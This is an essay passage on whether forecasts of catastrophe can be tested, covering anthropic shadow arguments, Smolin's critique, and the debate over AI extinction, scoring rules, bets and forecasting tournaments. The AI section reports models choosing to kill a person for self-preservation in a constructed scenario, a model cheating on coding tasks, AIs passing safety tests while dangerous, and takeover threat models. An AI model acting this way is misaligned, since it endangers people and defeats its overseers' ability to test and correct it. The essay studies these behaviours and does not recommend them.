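Evidence other than our survival could still count against a forecast of disaster, often before its date. In December 2004 astronomers gave Apophis, an asteroid too small to threaten humanity, about a 1 in 37 chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Within days, they found it in older images, recalculated its orbit and ruled out the impact. Similarly, a physicist can test a claim about vacuum decay against theory or the ages of planets.

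For larger impacts, Ćirković and colleagues suggest starting from small craters, because selection distorts their record less. Researchers could extrapolate from these to the large ones and compare the result with the mix of crater sizes on other planets and moons, without dating each crater. But nobody knows how small an impact has to be to leave the evolution of observers undisturbed, and the mix of sizes is an average over time, which would hide changes in the impact rate.

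They also see a possible test of the anthropic shadow in the debate over whether telescopes have missed a population of dark objects. Both sides of that debate cite the craters on Earth. If a better survey counted these objects directly, researchers could check whether Earth has fewer large, recent craters than they would expect from the count. A shortage would be some evidence of a selection effect, once they had allowed for erosion and chance.

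### Smolin's charge against anthropic reasoning

In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), the physicist Lee Smolin argues more broadly that the principle "cannot yield any falsifiable predictions" and so cannot be part of science. The argument he criticizes assumes that there are a vast number of other universes with different constants of nature, that the constants vary at random among them, and that universes like ours are rare. Whatever physicists discover about our universe, they can suppose that some universe in the collection has that property, so no discovery could contradict these assumptions. Statistical tests do not help, because the assumptions already imply that our universe is unusual.

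Smolin accepts ordinary selection effects, as long as we know about the filter independently. He considers Dicke's explanation of the age of the universe sound. To check whether a prediction depends on an anthropic premise, he asks which premise we would give up if the prediction failed. The astronomer Fred Hoyle famously predicted a particular energy state of the carbon nucleus, supposedly because life needs carbon. If experimenters had not found that state, Hoyle would have looked for another way carbon could form rather than doubt that life exists. His prediction followed from the abundance of carbon, and life was irrelevant to it.

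Ćirković and colleagues end their 2010 paper by answering Smolin, whom they take to claim that the anthropic principle lacks predictive power and practical importance. They reply that correcting for the anthropic shadow can greatly change estimates of the risk from eruptions and impacts, and that it exposes mistakes in the safety case for colliders. This reply addresses practical importance better than predictive power, and it succeeds only if the correction is right, which Thomas denies.

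The two sides may disagree less than this exchange suggests. If the Earth's crater record lacks deadly impacts because nobody would have survived to find them, that is a selection effect within one universe, which Smolin accepts in principle. His objection has more force against the claim that survival is no evidence of safety from vacuum decay. That claim may assume an enormous number of regions that we cannot observe, which resembles the assumption Smolin rejects.

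Predictions about unseen universes also depend on how we count observers. *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* shows this for the cosmological constant, which determines how empty space affects the expansion of the universe. A constant as large as the measured one is extremely improbable if we weight each universe by the number of observations its inhabitants could ever make, but much less improbable under other weightings.

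Smolin proposes that black holes create new universes, so most universes should have constants that are nearly ideal for producing black holes. He thinks physicists could refute this by finding a small change in the constants that would produce more black holes. *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* objects that the theory makes this claim only about *most* universes, so a supporter could always reply that ours is an exception. Smolin therefore has to assume that our universe is typical, and a critic can question that assumption.

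### Anthropic fragility

Some writers have tried to derive positive predictions from the anthropic shadow. Turchin and two anonymous co-authors predict "anthropic fragility", meaning that we probably live in a world where a catastrophe is long overdue and human beings could set it off by accident. Their definition has five parts:

1. A very probable sterilising catastrophe has failed to happen by pure luck.
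2. Its probability depends on something that slowly builds up, like the pressure in a balloon.
3. Beyond some threshold, the catastrophe becomes inevitable or much more likely.
4. Human actions push towards the threshold, or disturb the system in a way that has never happened before.
5. Nobody knows where the threshold is, because the past contains no examples.

To illustrate, they imagine a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has a 50% chance of exploding in any 100 million years and sterilising the planet. The chance of no explosion in 4.5 billion years is then 1 in 2^45, or about 1 in 35 trillion. Even so, we would have a 50% chance of surviving the next 100 million years, which is ample time to settle other planets. They worry that someone might send a probe into the core and set the reactor off.

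However, Turchin and his co-authors first describe the reactor as exploding at random, and a random explosion cannot be overdue. Going 4.5 billion years without one would not make the reactor any easier to set off. They also suggest that fuel might have accumulated, which would make the reactor more like the balloon, but the evidence for that would have to come from geology.

*A Pin and a Balloon* also accepts a limit on how lucky we should think we have been. Suppose planets in one universe have an even chance of lasting 100 million years, and planets in another have an even chance of lasting 200 million. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe would have about six million times as many habitable planets (2^22.5, though the paper gives 500 million), so we would be more likely to live there.

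Their main prediction is that a climate tipping point may be closer than the Earth's history suggests. They cite a simulation in which a planet covered by water has a second fairly stable state at an average temperature of 57°C, compared with about 15°C on Earth today. A climate between the two would move towards one or the other, so there must be a tipping point between them. Turchin argues that the Earth's sharp warming about 55 million years ago, which did not reach the hotter state, is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be here to know about it if it had.

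That reply does not invalidate the evidence. If the climate tips at a fixed temperature, a warm period that ended safely shows that the tipping point was higher than the temperature reached, no matter how many other planets' climates tipped. But selection could hide the danger if tipping at that temperature was a matter of chance. Conditions may also have changed since then, and Turchin mentions the unprecedented speed of present warming and the release of methane from the sea floor. Climate scientists can investigate both without anthropic reasoning.

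The general claim of fragility is compatible with anything we could observe. Turchin admits that even people who accept the claim cannot know what is fragile or how much disturbance it can withstand. After any harmless disturbance, a supporter could say that the threshold is a little further away, or that something else is fragile.

The climate prediction is easier to test. It would lose support if measurements showed that warming amplifies itself too weakly for a tipping point to be near, or if better models put the tipping point far above any temperature people could cause.

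Scientists can also test the premise that the Earth stayed habitable by luck. Turchin cites David Waltham, who compared the solar system with modelled planetary systems and found that the cycles in the Earth's orbit and tilt that affect its climate are unusually slow. Waltham put the probability of this by chance below 1 in 100,000 and suggested that observers may need the stable climate that slow cycles provide. If astronomers found that most planets of the Earth's size and age, with similar sunlight, had kept mild climates, the case for luck would be much weaker.

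### A forecast of war

In May 2025, the blogger akarlin applied the anthropic shadow to the near future. He assumes that AI at least as generally capable as humans will arrive soon, that it will be dangerous, and that making it safe will be hard. He concludes that we should take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe by the early 2030s that sets AI back by years or decades without killing everyone. It could be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, or an AI-linked biological attack that leads people everywhere to reject the technology. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

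His argument uses the strong self-sampling assumption, a version of SSA in which we reason as if our present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, instead of reasoning as if we were random observers. Histories in which humanity survives AI may contain vastly more of these moments, so he infers that we are probably in such a history. If AI would otherwise have killed everyone, something must have prevented it.

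The assumption alone does not lead to that conclusion, because it also supports the doomsday argument, which leads to the opposite one. To avoid that result, akarlin has to suppose that future beings will remember or simulate our time, and that these memories and simulations add to the number of moments like ours. Turchin raised another problem in a comment on the essay. He thought the delay would have to last about 1,000 years, rather than five, for observers after the war to outnumber those before it by enough.

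Unlike the general claim of fragility, the forecast has a date, so it is possible to list the outcomes.

| What happens by the mid-2030s | What a supporter could conclude |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe delays AI, and people survive | The forecast came true |
| The feared AI arrives without a catastrophe, and people survive | AI was safer than akarlin assumed, or humanity took a risk and got away with it |
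| Neither the catastrophe nor the AI arrives | AI was further away than he assumed |
| The AI arrives and kills everyone | The anthropic assumption was wrong, but nobody is left to conclude this |

A decade without a catastrophe would therefore count against his assumptions as a group. But Smolin's question is which premise a supporter would give up, and that is always one of the premises about AI. The anthropic premise would clearly be the false one only in the last row. akarlin acknowledges most of these possible explanations, including that the self-sampling premise is false.

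A war would not strongly support the anthropic premise either. He cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a war between the United States and China before 2035 a 13% chance. He does not claim that his reasoning makes this war certain, but even if it did, the war would favour his view over the forecast by less than 8 to 1.

He also finds hints of the shadow in past events, such as Taiwan's unlikely rise as a chipmaker, which he calls "perhaps programmed under the Anthropic Shadow". Popper similarly described Marxists who found confirmation of their theory on every page of the newspaper. Taiwan's chip industry has an ordinary history, some of which akarlin recounts, and it grew up decades before he made his forecast, so its rise cannot test that forecast.

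## Testing claims that AI will cause extinction

People also call forecasts of extinction from AI unfalsifiable for a reason unrelated to survival. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge at length against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent proponents of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, and they begin by remarking that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

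Companies train AI with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that its output scores better. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives engineers little control over the preferences the system acquires. They compare it to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing, though nobody could easily have predicted from this that humans would enjoy ice cream. They conclude that an AI trained by present methods would likewise acquire alien preferences and, once more powerful than people, would kill them as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

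Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the AI systems that come before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They do not require a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about these weaker systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily companies would get today's chatbots to behave in a friendly way, and have treated each new finding as compatible with what they always thought.

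Barnett and colleagues object that the theory rules out nothing anyone could observe before the danger arrives. The anthropic complaint is different, because it concerns a forecaster who refuses to count survival as evidence. Barnett and colleagues never mention anthropic reasoning. If Yudkowsky and Soares published a list of ways next year's chatbots will misbehave, they would answer Barnett and colleagues' objection even if they also believed that survival proves nothing. The two complaints are easy to confuse because both describe a forecaster who can go years without changing her mind.

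The charge that the theory is untestable is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory would "most naturally predict" that people catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. They also argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite fits a rival theory better. If they are right on either point, the theory makes some observations less probable than its rival does, so evidence can count against it. The essay makes a better case that the theory has poor evidence than that it is untestable.

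### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the good behaviour of present systems because they see a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try. They also argue that chatbots are noisy evidence, because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly and many different goals could lead a system to act that way.

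Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with dangerous goals would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 99% of the time. A pass would lower the probability that the system is dangerous only from 50% to 48%, while a failure would raise it from 50% to 91%. A pessimist can therefore reasonably treat failures as much stronger evidence than passes. But she can't ignore the passes, because thirty independent ones would lower the probability from 50% to about 5%.

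A million polite conversations with one chatbot amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, because the same training shaped them all. A system that recognised it was being tested might also pass however dangerous it was. But if dangerous systems pass a test exactly as often as harmless ones, they also fail it exactly as often. Anyone who gives passing no weight as evidence of safety therefore cannot consistently cite failing the same test as evidence of danger.

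Barnett and colleagues also doubt that the gap is sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to shut off like a simple tool, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which systems resist control in some circumstances but people still have time to notice and correct problems. They think such correction has already worked, because OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and patched faults. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI to enslaved dragons, which will roast their masters once fully grown, however quickly they grow.

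When a reader posted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replaced the dragons with a real example. Early members of the genus *Homo* were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further jump in intelligence let our species do so. The original poster guessed that the chance of one being dominating all others in the next ten years is below 0.001%. His guess is at least as hard to test as the pessimists' forecasts, since ten years without a takeover would barely favour it over an estimate of 10%.

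People can test the disagreement about the gap more directly. Barnett and colleagues' view gains support if corrections that worked on weaker systems keep working once systems have some ability to resist control, while Yudkowsky and Soares's view gains support if those corrections fail more often as systems become more capable. Neither result would settle what happens with a system that could defeat everyone.

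### A danger that science might not be able to see

A claim can be true even if it is hard to test. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal one could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economic principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The hypothesis may be impossible to test by either experiment or theory, and they take no position on whether it is true.

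Nobody should test the claim that AI will cause extinction by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one. That leaves formal models, but a model can test an argument only if it includes the things the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a rocket pointed straight at the Moon. A critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still cannot show whether the critic is right.

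They then list what a model would need in order to test a typical argument for extinction from AI.

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values exactly | Concepts such as "human" and "happy" are not basic elements of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal rewards taking the environment apart | An AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
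| Taken to the extreme, this kills everyone | Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
| A powerful AI gets round any restrictions | At least one way round them, such as copying itself or manipulating others | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

For a rigorous result, experts must also find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is close to optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but poker lacks most of the features in the table. They cannot do it for the real world, which has all of them. Each feature seems to make a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with every feature would be too complex to analyse. Extinction from AI might then be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

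They do not prove that an adequate model is impossible, and they suggest researchers could study parts of the problem separately with simpler models. The hypothesis also assumes an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. Such an AI may never exist, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still think extinction unlikely.

If they are right, it is unreasonable to dismiss the danger on the grounds that nobody has demonstrated it. But the difficulty of testing is also a problem for anyone very confident that the danger is real. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, and the lack of a decisive test does not support such a strong claim.

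### What each side cites

Researchers survive to report how existing AI systems behave whether the results are good or bad, so observer selection is no reason to ignore those results. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say match their theory's predictions. In one, several AI models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario constructed by the AI company Anthropic. In another, a model regularly cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and distinctly human forms of bad behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never appeared in the training data, mostly without trouble. Both accounts date from 2025, so they do not cover newer systems.

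The two sides are partly measuring different things. A constructed scenario can show that a system is capable of choosing to kill, but not how often it would do so elsewhere. One forum commenter complained that people dismiss such tests as artificial when they were only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible. Everyday use is better evidence of how often systems misbehave, but only when the systems have little power and users can notice the misbehaviour.

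Whether the misbehaviour is human or alien matters a great deal to the book's theory but less to the danger. Another commenter thought a single superintelligent *human* would also carry a high risk of disaster, because that person would have preferences, probably selfish ones, that other people do not share. If so, Barnett and colleagues could be right about alien motives without showing that superintelligence would be safe.

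A finding can also fit the theory without supporting it over its rivals. A commenter recalled a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Researchers have known for decades that a system may collect its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Optimists and pessimists who knew this history should both have expected modern chatbots to cheat on programming tasks, so the likelihood ratio for such cheating is close to 1.

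### Why a survivor's score rewards reporting zero

Forecasters can also be judged by scoring their predictions, as forecasting tournaments do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the two usual scoring rules. One uses the squared error of a forecast, and the other uses the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Both are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A short derivation, not taken from that report, shows that this does not hold for forecasts of extinction.

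Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of extinction by some date is *q*, and she reports *r*. Count extinction as 1 and survival as 0. The squared-error penalty is then *r*² if humanity survives and (1 − *r*)² if it does not, so she expects a penalty of

(1 − *q*)*r*² + *q*(1 − *r*)².

The derivative of this with respect to *r* is 2(*r* − *q*), which is zero when *r* = *q*, so her best report is her true belief. But after extinction nobody will be left to impose the second penalty. The only part that can affect her is (1 − *q*)*r*², and for any *q* below 1 this is smallest when *r* is zero.

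The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the risk is 20%.

| Probability she reports | Expected penalty if someone scores both outcomes | Expected penalty if only survivors keep score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Changing the scoring formula would not help. If a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is *q*, reports *r*, and receives a score *S*(*r*) only if she survives, her expected score is (1 − *q*)*S*(*r*). Her belief *q* only scales the total, so the same report maximizes her expected score whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 99%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risks because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event impossible when it happens, but no forecaster would be left to receive that penalty after extinction.

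Forecasters have noticed the incentive to give extinction a low probability. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a half-joking comment on Metaculus that the "optimal strategy" on extinction by 2100 is to give the lowest possible probability. A reply pointed out that the incentive hardly matters for a date so far away. Another commenter estimated that there is only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a forecaster will be alive in 2100, that Metaculus will still be running, and that the forecaster will care about the points. The incentive may be stronger for earlier dates.

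*Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), a question on Metaculus, had received answers from about 1,800 of the site's members by late 2025, and their combined forecast was 1%. They may all have answered honestly, but no future score can reward them for it. Metaculus has had more success in making near-extinction scoreable, defining it as a fall of at least 95% in the world's population within 25 years. Such a fall from today's eight billion would leave up to 400 million people. In September 2023, the aggregate forecast for a near-extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3.39%.

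Some scholars would penalise forecasters more for underestimating a risk than for overestimating it, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advise against this because they want forecasters to report their beliefs and leave policymakers to decide how cautious to be. They also predict that people who see disaster as imminent will be the most willing to exaggerate and then deny it. Incentives can therefore distort forecasts upwards as well as downwards.

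### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on the end of the world is useless to the pessimist, who can't collect if she wins. The optimist can solve this by paying first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, and his heirs get the money if he has died.

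If Yudkowsky valued an inflation-adjusted dollar equally in both years, he could expect to gain only if he put the chance of the world ending above 50%. But the bet doesn't show that he believed the chance was that high, because according to its terms, he wants the world to survive and is trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets.

A deeper difficulty, which Caplan recognises, is that the bet is mainly about interest rates. Doubling money in thirteen years requires a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Caplan could otherwise earn 2%, his $100 would grow to $129 by 2030. His savings and his winnings would both be worthless if the world ended, so the bet is better than saving whatever the chance of that, as long as Yudkowsky pays. Similarly, a pessimist who can borrow at 2% should prefer a loan to the bet, because she would repay neither if the world ended.

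*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date. That would double his money in less than four years, a return of more than 19% a year. Caplan thinks that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But even someone who puts the risk at 30% has, by their own estimate, a 70% chance of having to live with the debts, and they may care more about preventing the disaster than about spending.

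Colbourn has also made a larger bet of this kind, of €10,000, that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, his opponent puts the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million. Colbourn had told him that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom.

If the optimist pays first, he takes on the risk of not being paid later. In the comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay, an optimist and a critic of the essay discussed a bet that would run until the end of 2034. The optimist expected stocks to grow by 7.5% a year and thought there was a 75% chance that the critic would pay, so he calculated that he needed to receive at least 2.56 times his stake. He asked for three times. They moved towards a payment tied to the stock market, but had not settled the terms when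 the critic put off the decision for a month or two.

A list of settled bets would also be misleading, because it could only show optimists winning. Caplan's two bets on the same date will count as only one observation of survival, even if a hundred other people make the same bet.

Bets on something other than extinction avoid this problem. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), one group, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted income per person in the United States will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The other group, which includes the economist Benjamin Moll, staked $240,000 that it will not. Ignoring interest, the first group should expect to profit if it puts the chance of such growth above 20%. Both groups can expect to see the result unless AI kills everyone first. The absence of explosive growth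 would count against forecasts that assume AI will soon transform the economy, but its occurrence would not show that AI is dangerous.

### Scoring by agreement

Another approach is to score forecasters on how well they predict each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with strong records into separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and give larger prizes for closer predictions. Organisers can calculate the scores immediately, even for a question that nobody will be able to answer for a century.

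One worry is that forecasters rewarded for agreeing might settle on an answer that took little effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, no one could gain by changing her answer alone. But suppose everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the careful work, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same number. Then the other two can win only by doing it as well.

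In a randomised experiment using questions whose answers could be checked, people scored in this way were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third with neither incentive. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the method works for extinction, where nobody can check whether forecasters who agree are also accurate. If all the forecasters share a mistaken assumption, they can predict each other perfectly and still be wrong. A forecaster who suspects the mistake may score better by keeping her doubts to herself. The method's designers hope to reduce such problems by using well-calibrated forecasters in large teams that share information.

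The three-person example also assumes that careful forecasters will reach the same answer. A forecasting tournament on human extinction soon gave reason to doubt this.

### The extinction tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. Some were experts on these threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. The institute reported the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

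| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite rewards for good arguments. The forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. If that skill reflects good general judgement, this is some evidence for the lower estimates. But people may also find it easier to predict majority views that they already share.

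Neither group's median should be treated as precise. A reader of the report said that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. The experts may also have been an atypical sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

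By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the accuracy of the optimists and the pessimists. The two groups had nearly identical accuracy overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds that both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

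Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four questions about AI progress, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The AI results are evidence against the view that AI is safe because it will advance slowly, but much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control advanced AI.

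Short-run accuracy might fail to separate the two sides simply because they made similar predictions. One reader noted that the participants most and least worried about AI had agreed to a surprising extent on 45 short-run questions. When two people make the same prediction, its result cannot show which of them is right about something else. Their theories agree about the near future, so the likelihood ratio is 1 even if every observer survives.

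In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12% respectively. The institute tried to find questions on which the groups would disagree, and the groups looked for events that could be checked by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being in that time. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do serious harm and how bad it would be.

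More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. They cover advanced AI, employment in rich countries, and how much of the American economy comes from software and information services. The institute plans to check again whether the more accurate forecasters see the long-run risks differently.
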